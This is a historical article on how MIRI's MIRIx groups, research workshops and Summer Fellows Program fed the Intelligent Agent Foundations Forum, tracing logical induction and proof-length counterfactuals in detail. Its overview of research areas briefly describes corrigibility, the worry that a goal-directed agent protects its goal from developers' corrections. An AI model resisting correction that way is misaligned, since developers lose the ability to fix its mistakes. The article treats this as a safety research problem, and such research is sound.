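# How MIRIx groups, research workshops and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program fed the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum

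## What were the three channels, and how could an outsider post on the forum?

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a website for mathematical research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started it in 2014 and opened it to outside contributors in March 2015. The AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018. MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Besides the forum, MIRI backed three kinds of meeting where outsiders could learn its research problems and work on them: local groups called MIRIx, multi-day research workshops, and a residential course called the MIRI Summer Fellows Program.

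Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, decide and trust its own reasoning. An agent here is any system that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to pursue a goal. MIRI's researchers worried that a machine far better than people at solving problems, and able to modify itself, might pursue some stand-in for the goal its developers intended.

The forum invited posts on six main problem areas. Decision theory covers choices in a world that contains predictions of the agent's own behaviour, where following the standard theories can lead to poor choices. Logical uncertainty concerns statements that logic already makes true or false but that nobody has yet worked out. The textbook Bayesian reasoner knows every logical consequence of its evidence at once, which no real reasoner can do. Work on reflective world-models addresses the fact that an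 agent is part of the world it is modelling and can, for instance, damage its own hardware and change how it will think later.

Corrigibility is the problem of building a system that lets its developers correct their mistakes, even though an agent with a goal usually has reason to protect that goal from change. Vingean reflection concerns self-trust, meaning that an agent that rewrites itself should be able to conclude that the new version will serve its goals better. Simple models fail here for a reason similar to Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently strong consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. One repair lets the agent put off acting forever. Value learning, the last area, is the problem of getting a machine to learn human values that people have never managed to write down. In MIRI's technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*,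 Soares and Fallenstein grouped world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection under "highly reliable agent designs" and gave error tolerance and value specification their own sections.

### MIRIx groups

MIRI announced MIRIx on 29 May 2014, offering to cover the expenses of workshops that mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers organised themselves. A workshop could be as informal as some friends meeting to read MIRI's papers, scribble on whiteboards and go out to dinner, or a group could spend several days working on one problem. In some cases a MIRI researcher would come to the first meeting, or join by Skype, to give tutorials and answer questions.

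On its programme page, MIRI gave three reasons for funding the groups. It wanted more people to think about AI safety problems, and it wanted to find researchers to invite to its own workshops and researchers to hire. The last two reasons were about recruitment, and MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) called the programme a key part of its "prospecting and development pipeline". By then there were 14 active groups. MIRI was inviting promising members to its summer workshops and had begun to pay especially productive ones for part-time remote research.

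An ordinary meeting could be very small. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes one with four people in Waterloo, Canada, on 7 February 2015. They looked over three texts on logical uncertainty and spent most of their time on a 2014 paper by Paul Christiano. They worked out why its rule for updating beliefs uses Bregman divergence, a measure of how far one set of values lies from another. One participant noticed a connection with quantum logic, and Eisenstat explained a flaw in a family of priors related to one that Benya Fallenstein had proposed. Eisenstat thought afterwards that the group most needed to learn first-order logic, and offered to lecture on it.

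The reading group mainly studied, though it also produced a few research ideas. Three months later, Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop in Berkeley. That fits the plan to invite promising MIRIx members, but the reading group may not have been the reason. Other groups did original research, especially the one in Los Angeles, whose work led to logical induction, MIRI's 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to logical statements.

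### Research workshops

The workshops were older than MIRIx and harder to get into. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists the dates and participants of five workshops in 2013, most of them a week long. The April workshop ran for three weeks and took on several problems at once. It produced, among other things, a paper on how programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other.

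Getting such results into print was slow. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to speed this up, in which participants wrote up seven results in rough form during the workshop and in the days just after.

MIRI held only one workshop in 2014, in May, and said its staff needed time to write up existing results and to recruit. MIRI (2014) listed nine participants, all of whom had attended earlier workshops. Outsiders with a strong mathematics background could apply for later workshops.

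The main opening for newcomers came the following year, when MIRI held six introductory workshops between May and August 2015, three on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. Each lasted three days and had nine to eleven participants, always including Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky from MIRI. Researchers from different backgrounds discussed the open problems in one area of the agenda and began projects. MIRI's list points to write-ups of those projects for all six workshops, so some forum posts can be tied to a particular workshop rather than only to someone who attended one.

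Later workshops alternated between the two kinds of guest. Most guests at a November 2016 workshop were veterans, while a March 2017 workshop was for people with technical training who had not worked much with MIRI before.

### The Summer Fellows Program

MIRI's partner in the third channel was the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques. CFAR ran the first program from 7 to 26 July 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The organisers admitted it was a last-minute idea, and at first they would run it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They looked for mathematical aptitude and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites. Invited participants paid no fee, and those in exceptional need could get help with travel.

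For the second year, MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) promised two weeks devoted to helping new researchers contribute to the technical agenda. In the event the program took 16 days in June, and MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* gives the schedule:

1. a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a rest day;
2. a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda;
3. three days of joint work on research topics, much like a MIRI workshop, followed by another day off;
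4. three days of assorted activities, among them forecasting practice, one-to-one meetings with MIRI researchers and planning for future research and collaborations.

Only three of the 16 days went to research, which was probably too little time for most fellows to finish a theorem. MIRI said the program focused on new problem-solving skills, mathematical intuitions and a crash course in its active projects. It also noted that the program had been useful for finding people to hire. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* describes a similar mix of rationality training, an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of hands-on research, with free food and lodging and a requirement to stay on site.

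### A forum apart from LessWrong

Before the forum existed, much of the public discussion of these problems took place on LessWrong, a group blog about human rationality. Research on "Friendly AI", MIRI's older name for its subject, had never been entirely on topic there. When MIRI's people sent academics to read the decision-theory posts, the academics wondered why people on the same site were discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

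Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, also had a more practical reason. A number of results had gone unwritten because each would have needed pages of motivation and context to stand alone as a report. Forum readers already knew the background, so a short post would be enough. The quick write-ups of December 2013 were meant to fix the same delay.

Timelines Wiki dates the forum's launch to 4 November 2014, when it did not yet have a name. In the first welcome post, Fallenstein explained that anyone could read the site but only invited people could post or comment, and that others would probably have to wait until early 2015 at the earliest to contribute.

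In December 2014 Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, asked LessWrong readers to help name the forum, and presented it and MIRIx as parts of one plan. MIRIx, a new research guide and the coming technical agenda were meant to prepare a wider range of mathematically able people to contribute, and the forum would let them collaborate and keep up with one another's ideas. Bensinger wanted to avoid words such as "friendly" and "normative", which might make MIRI look like a group of technophobes or moral philosophers. A postdoc in differential geometry replied that "engineering" in the title would also have been a reason to stay away. "Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum" was the sixth of the seven names on Bensinger's list.

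MIRI announced the public launch on 18 March 2015. The EA Forum dates LaVictoire's welcome to new contributors to 23 March, but MIRI's announcement quotes from it, so the welcome must have been written by 18 March. Within days, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor added digests of recent work on three of the forum's topics, which gave newcomers somewhere to start reading.

### From a first link to membership

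The organisers wanted a forum where the public could follow a high-level conversation and a few new people at a time could join it. They took advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and borrowed its idea of giving users more privileges as they build a record.

1. The newcomer signed up with a Facebook account. This was a cheap defence against spam, and it annoyed people straight away: one commenter in Oxford pointed out that many productive researchers there had no account. The organisers agreed that a Google login was a high priority but were short of developer time.
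2. A non-member could not write a post on the forum itself, only submit a titled link to something published elsewhere, such as an article on a personal blog. At this stage only the members and the newcomer could see the link.
3. One Like from a member allowed other members to reply. Only members could give Likes.
4. A second Like made the link visible to everybody.
5. A newcomer who had linked to good original work could then receive membership from the administrators, and with it the right to post, comment and give Likes. In one account the organisers spoke of "a few links" and in another simply of some good content, and they warned that the details would change.

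For example, a graduate student in logic might prove a small result about agents that reason about their own source code, write it up on a blog, log in to the forum through Facebook and submit the link. If a member reads the proof and gives it a Like, other members can reply in a thread that the public cannot see. One of them might point out a gap in the second lemma, which the student then repairs on the blog. When a second member gives the link a Like, it becomes visible to all visitors.

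At this point the student would have run into a flaw that a real contributor reported in the first days. Comments by non-members also needed two Likes, so visitors who weren't logged in could see the student's link but not the student's answers to questions about it. The organisers considered this a good feature request. Suppose the student links to two more pieces over the following months and the administrators send an invitation. The student can then post directly and help decide which other newcomers' contributions the public sees.

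Getting two Likes was easier than writing a piece of mathematics without feedback from the forum and choosing a subject its members cared about. A MIRIx group or a workshop could help with both the writing and the choice of subject, and this was how the meetings best complemented the forum.

The system also favoured people who had already published or had ties to MIRI. Many of the first users came from a closed email group on decision theory, which the forum replaced, or had written on the subject for LessWrong. The eight early posts that MIRI picked out at the launch had six authors: Vladimir Slepnev, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Christiano, Fallenstein, Soares and LaVictoire. All six had already attended MIRI's workshops, visited as researchers or joined the staff.

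### The quarrel over machine learning

The launch rules listed "recent advances in artificial intelligence and machine learning" as off topic, along with existential risk, effective altruism, general philosophy of mind and anything nobody could yet usefully formalise. Some LessWrong readers objected. One thought the wording would put off AI researchers friendly to safety work. Another called the forum an ivory tower and refused to take part.

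The organisers answered that the forum had to be about groundwork for safety research that could hold up against smarter-than-human AI, and that there were plenty of other places to discuss the latest techniques. The second critic rejected this division, arguing that theory and practice usually advance together. A recommendation system that its makers could stop from showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics, the critic said, would be useful at once, and researchers would learn something from it about the larger problem. The critic also thought that work on idealised reasoners with unlimited computing power was probably a waste, since real systems would look nothing like them.

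A commenter who was working for MIRI while taking a master's degree in AI gave the fullest reply, arguing that it made sense to ask first what a safe design would look like with unlimited computing power, because that question was easier, and then how far practical algorithms could replace the ideal parts. The commenter would also have allowed more topics than the rules did. In the commenter's view, a post arguing that deep learning could or could not learn human values would be on topic, as would a small-scale demonstration of value learning, but a report of an algorithm's performance on standard tasks would not.

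The organisers then replaced "recent advances" with "general advances", changed the ban on whatever resisted formalisation to one on "non-technical philosophizing", and added an exception for anything applied directly to one of the forum's subjects. The draft rules, from a few days before the launch, had contained a similar exception, so part of the dispute was over a clause that had been dropped. The new wording allowed semi-formal work and machine learning applied to alignment, but it did not adopt the critic's main point, that safety theory should develop alongside working systems. MIRI later moved some way in that direction when, in August 2016, it held the first of four workshops for people with machine-learning backgrounds, on long-term safety problems that they could model in current systems.

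## How did the Los Angeles group's work lead to logical induction?

Logical induction has the best-documented origin of any result that came through the three channels. Scott Garrabrant, its main author, wrote an account that gives dates, *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, and papers and forum posts from those years support much of it.

### Two people at a meetup

In 2013 Garrabrant, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was wondering how to merge different probabilities for the same fact. An agent might give two statements different probabilities and only later discover that they are logically equivalent. Garrabrant's general procedure was to find a set of statements whose probabilities should add up to 1 but do not, adjust those probabilities so that they do, and repeat.

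In December 2013 Garrabrant described this proposal to Abram Demski, whom he took to be just a smart person from the local LessWrong meetup. Demski, of the University of Southern California, had published a method for the same problem in 2012 and was almost the only other person working on it. He thought Garrabrant's proposal was either wrong or equivalent to his own. Garrabrant later agreed, and called the meeting very lucky.

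In April 2014 the two started what Garrabrant calls the first MIRIx, to work on logical uncertainty and this proposal in particular. MIRI had not yet announced its programme, and Garrabrant had not contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop. By the second meeting, on 14 June, the group was calling itself MIRIxLosAngeles and MIRI was paying for refreshments. Invitees needed some mathematics but no experience in AI.

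The group gave up on the proposal when it realised that learning "A implies B" could sharply lower the probability of B. This cannot happen in ordinary probability theory, because "A implies B" is true whenever B is true. Learning the implication therefore divides the probability of B by the probability of the implication, which is at most 1. If B had probability 0.4 and the implication 0.8, B should rise to 0.5.

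In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI and talked with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. They presented the abandoned idea anyway. At some point they all discussed what probability to give the claim that a very late digit of a number is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new project to the Los Angeles group.

### The Benford test

The project took its name from Benford's law, which describes the first digits of many naturally occurring numbers. The digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and about 5% with 9. Powers of 3 provably follow the law.

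The third Ackermann number, written 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than 7.6 trillion levels. Its first digit is fixed, but the number is so large that probably nobody will ever know what that digit is. If someone has to say quickly how likely it is to be a 1, the sensible answer is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301.

An algorithm passes the Benford test if the probability it gives to "the nth Ackermann number begins with 1" approaches 0.301 as n grows. In the original forum post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant made an exception for when n is a power of 10, because the nth Ackermann number is then also a power of 10 and so begins with 1. Later versions used a similar sequence built only from 3s, which needs no exception.

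The test uses an endless sequence because a single sentence is too easy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) quotes Garrabrant's explanation that a machine that searches through all proofs will eventually give the right answer to any provable or disprovable sentence. The questions therefore have to get harder as the machine gets more computing time.

A programmer could still cheat by writing 0.301 into the algorithm. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar et al., 2015) therefore generalises the test. The algorithm must find the right probability for every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a weighted coin. The paper calls such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Each sentence in it must be provable or disprovable, and a fast program must be able to recognise which sentences belong.

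The remaining condition is that no fast program can pick out a part of the sequence with noticeably different odds. Take any such program, k bits long, and let r be the fraction of provable sentences among the first m that it picks. For some constant c, the same for every program and every m from 3 upwards,

|r − p| < c · k · √(log log m) / √m

Suppose that c is 1, p is 0.301 and the program is 10 bits long. Among the first 10,000 sentences the program picks, the fraction that are provable may differ from 0.301 by as much as 0.149, which rules out very little. For the first million the margin is 0.016, so between about 28.5% and 31.7% of them must be provable. For the first 100 million the margin is 0.0017.

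The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running average of random tosses strays from its expected value. If c is large enough, a real coin's average stays within the margin with probability 1, but it wouldn't if the margin shrank any faster. The margin is wider for longer programs because there are more of them, and some will pick an unusual sample by luck.

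Nobody has proved that the Benford sentences form an irreducible pattern. The paper assumes that they do, which seems reasonable, and its theorem about the general test does not depend on this assumption.

### A failed attempt and an ugly success

The group worked on the test for about six months and failed repeatedly. Garrabrant wrote up one failure in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (2015) because it was surprising. The approach borrowed from Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program and favours short ones. To answer a question, the algorithm first worked out the true answers to a much smaller number of earlier questions. It then drew programs at random, short ones more often, until it found one that quickly answered them all correctly, and used that program's guess for the new question.

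There was a good argument that this would work. A program that gives the wrong probability to the Benford sentences can be patched to answer "true" to them 30.1% of the time. The patch adds a fixed number of bits to the program's length, but the patched program's advantage grows with every Benford sentence it has to answer, so in the long run the advantage should outweigh the added length.

But the algorithm selects programs that get all the answers right together, so it favors programs that tie new answers to old guesses. For example, an early question might be whether a smaller and a larger number either both begin with 1 or both do not. A program has no time to compute either number's first digit, so the best it can do is guess "yes" with probability 0.301² + 0.699², or about 0.58.

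Much later the program has to answer whether the larger number begins with 1. By then it has time to compute the smaller number's first digit, which is 1. If it guessed "yes" before, it can be right on both questions only by answering "yes" again, and if it guessed "no", it has to answer "no". A program that ignores its earlier guess is more likely to get one of the two wrong and be eliminated. The surviving programs therefore answer "yes" about 58% of the time, when the right figure is 30%.

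Garrabrant's first example of this was less clear-cut, and a commenter doubted that it worked. The discussion settled on a narrower version with only these two kinds of question. The algorithm seemed bound to fail on that version, though nobody had written a formal proof.

In March 2015 Garrabrant found an algorithm that passes the Benford test. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a search for a given sentence's reference class, a simple set of sentences that includes it. If the truth values in the set look like coin tosses, the share of sentences that are true is a good probability for the given sentence.

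The algorithm tries out many candidate probabilities and puts each through a kind of contest:

1. An objecting program picks out a set of sentences that includes the one in question.
2. A replying program picks out another such set.
3. The algorithm takes the sentences that are in both sets and already settled, and compares the share that are true with the candidate probability. The reply is poor if the two are far apart, given the number of cases, or if the replying program is long.
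4. The algorithm chooses the candidate that has the best reply to its most damaging objection.

Suppose the sentence belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability 0.301. The pattern itself is a good reply to every objection to the candidate 0.301, because no fast program can find a part of the pattern with very different odds. The pattern is also the damaging objection to the candidate 0.5. Any short program used as a reply will overlap with the pattern in a set where about 30% of the sentences are true, and the mismatch with 0.5 counts for more as the cases accumulate. The algorithm's answers therefore approach 0.301. They do not have to agree with any earlier guess, a requirement that made the Solomonoff approach fail.

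Garrabrant thought the algorithm "really hacky and ugly". It was also far too slow for practical use.

### What the workshop and the fellows program added

Writing up the result was going to be a chore, so Garrabrant asked MIRI for a summer job to turn it into a paper, but became a contractor instead. In May 2015, Garrabrant attended a MIRI workshop for the first time. The workshop set aside time for participants to write forum posts, and Garrabrant began using such posts as motivation while doing research and working on the paper. The resulting series, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, covered the test, the failed attempt, the assumptions and the proof. Vanessa Kosoy, another forum contributor, later produced a version of the test.

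The workshop helped get a result written down two months after Garrabrant found it. Fallenstein had this use in mind for the forum.

During this work, Garrabrant noticed that the new algorithm might never settle on a probability even for a single sentence. The probabilities in Demski's 2012 method did settle on coherent values, which obey the laws of probability and logic, but unlike the new algorithm, it gave no useful estimate of a hard computation's result before running it. Garrabrant's next goal was a single algorithm with both strengths. The 2015 paper ends with the question of whether one exists.

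Garrabrant took the first noticeable step towards logical induction at the Summer Fellows Program in July 2015, when he defined a subgoal called inductive coherence. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) explains why coherence in the limit is too weak. An algorithm could assign a theorem any probability until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still be coherent in the limit. If the theorem is about the output of a program, the algorithm might not assign it a sensible probability until it had run the program.

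Inductive coherence therefore puts conditions on sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly, even if proving them takes enormously longer. As the algorithm goes on to later sentences in a sequence:

- the probability it gives to a contradiction must approach 0;
- its probabilities must converge if each sentence provably implies the next;
- for three sequences, if exactly one of the three sentences is provably true at every step, their probabilities must approach a total of 1.

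The third condition is stronger than it looks because it requires the algorithm to recognise a pattern of theorems even if each proof is far longer than the last. If one sequence consists of theorems and the other two consist only of contradictions, exactly one sentence in each trio is true. The contradictions' probabilities approach 0, so the theorems' probabilities must approach 1.

Garrabrant left the program with a definition but no algorithm that met it. A couple of months later, Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method met the definition.

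Meanwhile, MIRI announced the finished Benford paper on 30 September 2015. Three of its six authors, including Garrabrant, were at UCLA, and a fourth, Demski, was at the University of Southern California. A note on the paper acknowledges MIRI's financial support. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI was a co-author of the version presented at a conference on artificial general intelligence in July 2016.

### The gambler

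In December 2015 Garrabrant began working for MIRI full time. By then there was a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test, which combined hypotheses that did not have to make a prediction every day. In January 2016 Garrabrant passed a stronger version of the test using a lemma that Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, had proved for another purpose. They began to write a paper, probably *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), on using the results of smaller computations to predict ones that are too large to run.

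Garrabrant had the decisive idea while walking to work in February 2016. He realised that an algorithm that fails the Benford test and one that is not coherent in the limit have the same weakness. If a gambler with limited starting money could bet at either algorithm's probabilities, the gambler could win without limit.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) turns this into a stock market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the sentence. The traders are programs that buy and sell shares each day based on the prices.

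Suppose an algorithm keeps pricing shares in the Benford sentences at $0.10. A trader buys a share in one sentence, waits until someone settles it, and then buys a share in another. After 1,000 purchases, the trader has spent $100. About 301 of the shares have paid $1 each, so the trader is about $201 ahead and can carry on forever. It doesn't need to know which sentences are true, only that the shares are too cheap. If the price were $0.50, it could make money by selling shares instead.

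The trader has to wait because of how the paper measures its risk. If it bought a share every day without waiting, its unsettled shares would pile up, and as far as anyone could tell, they might all be worthless. Its possible losses would then have no limit, so its winnings would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof therefore never holds more than one unsettled share in total.

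An algorithm that is incoherent in the limit loses money to a different kind of trader. Suppose two sentences cannot both be true, and their prices have settled at $0.30 and $0.20, while a share in "one or the other is true" costs $0.60. Every day, the trader can buy one share in each sentence for a total of $0.50 and sell a share in the combination for $0.60. The payments cancel whatever turns out to be true, so the trader keeps $0.10 each time.

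The shorter paper *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader (one that chooses its strategy in polynomial time) exploits. A trader exploits a market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

The remaining difficulty was to show that such a market can exist, since its prices depend on trades that depend on the prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its own price is below $0.50, and a trader could buy it below that price and sell it otherwise. No price would stop this trader from trading. When Garrabrant described the idea at the office, Taylor was the first to suggest requiring traders to respond continuously to prices, so that a tiny change in price cannot make them suddenly switch from buying to selling. A trader who buys at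 one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

The same day, Garrabrant and Taylor proved that there is a market no continuous gambler can exploit, and that this market passes the Benford test and is coherent in the limit. The final construction gives each fast trader a budget and combines them all into one, with each successive trader weighted less. Each day, it sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

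The researchers spent the next six months tidying up the theory, and for much of that time were unsure whether to make it public. The algorithm hardly needed to change. It resolved the question at the end of the Benford paper, and inductive coherence followed as a special case. It also had many properties that nobody had designed into it, such as accurate estimates of its own probabilities. It is useless in practice because it is extremely slow and there is no computable bound on how long its probabilities will take to become accurate.

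### How much was due to MIRI?

The Los Angeles group already existed when it joined the MIRIx programme. Its two founders, Garrabrant and Demski, met through LessWrong and had been working on the problem for months before MIRI paid for anything. By August they were at MIRI discussing logical uncertainty, and Garrabrant proposed the Benford test soon after that visit. The conversation about late digits probably influenced the test, but Garrabrant does not say how much.

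MIRI's role then grew as it gave Garrabrant a contract, time to write and eventually a full-time job with colleagues who knew the relevant mathematics. Taylor's contribution is the best evidence that working at MIRI mattered, because it came within hours of the idea it completed. Garrabrant might have reached the same proof alone, but probably would have taken longer.

The central idea is harder to credit to any of the meetings. Philosophers have argued since Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s that a rational person's beliefs should not let a bookmaker win money from them with certainty, and *Logical Induction* cites those arguments as a key inspiration. In 2016 Garrabrant added two precise requirements to be met together, one from the Los Angeles group's project and the other from Demski's earlier work. He had been trying to combine them for about ten months.

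A later dispute about the quality of MIRI's papers also suggests that choosing the right problem was a large part of the achievement. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had reviewed some of the papers and found them technically unimpressive. Someone replying to the EA Forum question *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?* agreed about *Inductive Coherence* and the paper with Soares and Taylor, saying that their results were easy to get once one was looking for them and that the main proof in the second had taken less than a week. The respondent praised only Garrabrant's own advance. If this assessment is right, the Los Angeles group's most useful product was the Benford test, which gave Garrabrant a definite problem to bring to MIRI.

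## Which other forum results came from workshops and outside researchers?

The best evidence that a forum post came out of a meeting is a statement by its author. A statement by MIRI is nearly as good, although MIRI paid for the meetings and had some reason to present them as productive. If the only evidence is that the author belonged to a MIRIx group or once attended a workshop, the meeting may not have contributed to the post.

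By this test, the clearest workshop product on the forum, apart from Garrabrant's work on logical uncertainty, is a May 2015 conjecture about logical counterfactuals. Sam Eisenstat refuted both versions of it. Vanessa Kosoy's optimal predictors and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's self-reflective distribution were also substantial work, but their only connection to the meetings is their authors' ties to MIRI.

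### Why an agent that works by proof needs counterfactuals

Suppose a program has to choose between $5 and $10, and its code leads it to take the $5. "The program takes the $10" is then logically false, just as "2 + 2 = 5" is. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so it is true both that if the program takes the $10 it gets nothing and that if it takes the $10 it gets a million dollars. A logical counterfactual would have to pick out the sensible answer, that it gets $10.

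MIRI's researchers studied agents that look for a proof of what each action would bring and take the action with the best proven result. If such an agent were choosing between $5 and $10 and found a proof that taking the $10 would bring nothing, it would take the $5. That choice would make the proven statement true, so the agent would have chosen badly without making a logical error.

*Troll Bridge*, a later post about Eisenstat's results, describes a common safeguard called the chicken rule. If an agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. As long as its axioms are consistent, it can therefore never prove in advance which action it will reject. The rule blocks the simplest bad proofs but does not define a good counterfactual. In a review of MIRI's 2015 work, Malo Bourgon (2016) called the lack of logical counterfactuals a serious weakness of proof-based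 decision theory.

### The proof-length conjecture

According to Bourgon, Garrabrant proposed the conjecture during MIRI's first workshop of 2015, held on 4–6 May. It applies to any two statements A and B. If the shortest proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not B", then B would really follow if A were true.

For example, suppose a casino will pay $100 if the trillionth digit of π is a 7, but the digit is something else. The sensible conclusion, that the casino pays if the digit is a 7, has a one-line proof, because that is the rule of the bet. The only way to prove that it doesn't pay if the digit is a 7 is to calculate the digit, show that it is not a 7 and use the fact that anything follows from a falsehood.

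Another forum post, *an approach to logical counterfactuals inspired by the demski prior*, gave some indirect support. It describes a procedure that assumes A, draws further sentences at random and accepts those that fit. If a simple proof leads from A to B, the procedure will probably accept the steps of that proof before it reaches B, and it then has to accept B.

Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" undefined and suggested reading it as "half" until somebody found a counterexample. Most people at the workshop at first thought the conjecture had to be wrong. After failing to find a counterexample, they began calling it the "Trolljecture".

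### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat, who had attended the workshop, later found a counterexample and posted it as a comment under Garrabrant's post. Another member questioned one step, Eisenstat supplied the missing argument, and two members encouraged him to turn the comment into a post. This was more direct than the arrangement described in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013), where workshop results came out as separate reports and readers had to go to a blog post to discuss them.

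The full version is Eisenstat's *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* (2015). It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Mathematicians are confident that PA is consistent, but PA cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's theorem.

An agent has two possible actions. Action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 would yield 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

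In fact there is no such proof, so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Since PA is consistent, it seems clear that action 1 would have paid 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0:

1. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA must be consistent, because otherwise the payoff would be 0.
2. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 pays 10, so there must be such a proof. PA can check that proof and so can also prove that the agent takes action 1.
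3. Since PA is consistent, it cannot also prove that action 1 pays 0. It follows that the supposition in step 1 is consistent with PA.
4. PA together with the supposition has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. The supposition must therefore be false, and PA has proved that action 1 pays 0.

PA cannot prove the opposite claim, that action 1 would not give 0. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if PA were inconsistent, the agent would find its proof, take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule this out. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had chosen differently, it would have got 0. It also implies that arithmetic would then have been inconsistent, which is absurd.

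The conjecture compares a short proof with a long one, but here one of the proofs does not exist. Eisenstat dealt with this by limiting the length of the proofs that the agent searches. PA can then prove the opposite claim by running the agent to show that it takes action 2, but that proof has to be longer than the limit, while the bad proof stays short.

The conjecture wrongly makes a payoff of 0 certain, and this can't be defended on the grounds that someone reasoning only from PA does not know that PA is consistent. Such a person should be unsure whether the payoff would be 10 or 0.

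Eisenstat traced the error to step 2, which reasons backwards from the agent's action to its cause. This is valid logic but a poor way to judge the effects of an action. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make rain more likely. With ordinary causes, researchers can draw a diagram of what influences what and cut the links that lead into the action. Eisenstat pointed out that nobody yet had a good equivalent for logical statements.

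### The revised conjecture

The next version came from MIRI's workshop of 28–30 August 2015. In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire (2015) traced it to a conversation there with Jonathan Lee of Cambridge and Holger Dell of Saarland University, and MIRI also lists the post as the write-up of projects begun at that workshop. Lee had attended MIRI workshops in 2013, but MIRI lists Dell only for this one.

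LaVictoire's version starts from premises that contradict each other, so that every statement has a proof and only the lengths differ. If d(S) is the length of the shortest proof of a statement S from those premises, the value of S is

v(S) = d(not S) / (d(S) + d(not S))

If the shortest proof of S takes 100 steps and the shortest proof of its opposite takes 900, S has a value of 0.9.

In Eisenstat's example, the premises would include both "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". A short proof then shows from the payoff rule that the payoff is 10. A proof that it isn't 10 has to go through Gödel's theorem, which makes it much longer. The value of "the payoff is 10" is therefore close to 1, as it should be.

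LaVictoire saw some weaknesses in the formula. When the premises lead quickly to a contradiction, no statement can have a value near 0 or 1, because anything has a short proof. That may be reasonable for a world in which a simple sum comes out differently. But the formula cannot account for how mathematicians once reasoned quite sensibly in a version of set theory that contained a short contradiction, which they had not noticed until Bertrand Russell pointed it out.

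LaVictoire was not very confident in the new conjecture and hoped that a counterexample would at least be enlightening. Eisenstat found one, and later said there was nothing deep about it, since it is easy to produce statements that are hard to evaluate. A proof's length depends on how hard a fact is to work out, which may have nothing to do with what the agent's action affects.

MIRI eventually rejected the proof-length approaches, though its researchers continued to give them some thought. Bourgon listed the results of Garrabrant, Eisenstat, LaVictoire, Lee and Dell as formally unpublished, so this work moved from a meeting to the forum but did not become a paper. It was still useful, because the exchange on the forum settled whether the conjecture was true, which the workshop had failed to do.

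Eisenstat's troll bridge problem, originally a counterexample to proof-length counterfactuals, also causes trouble for agents that reason with probabilities. *Troll Bridge* describes a troll that blows up a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth -10 and staying put is worth 0. Under its chicken rule, the agent crosses if it is certain that it will not cross, which the troll considers a bad reason. Otherwise the agent compares expected payoffs.

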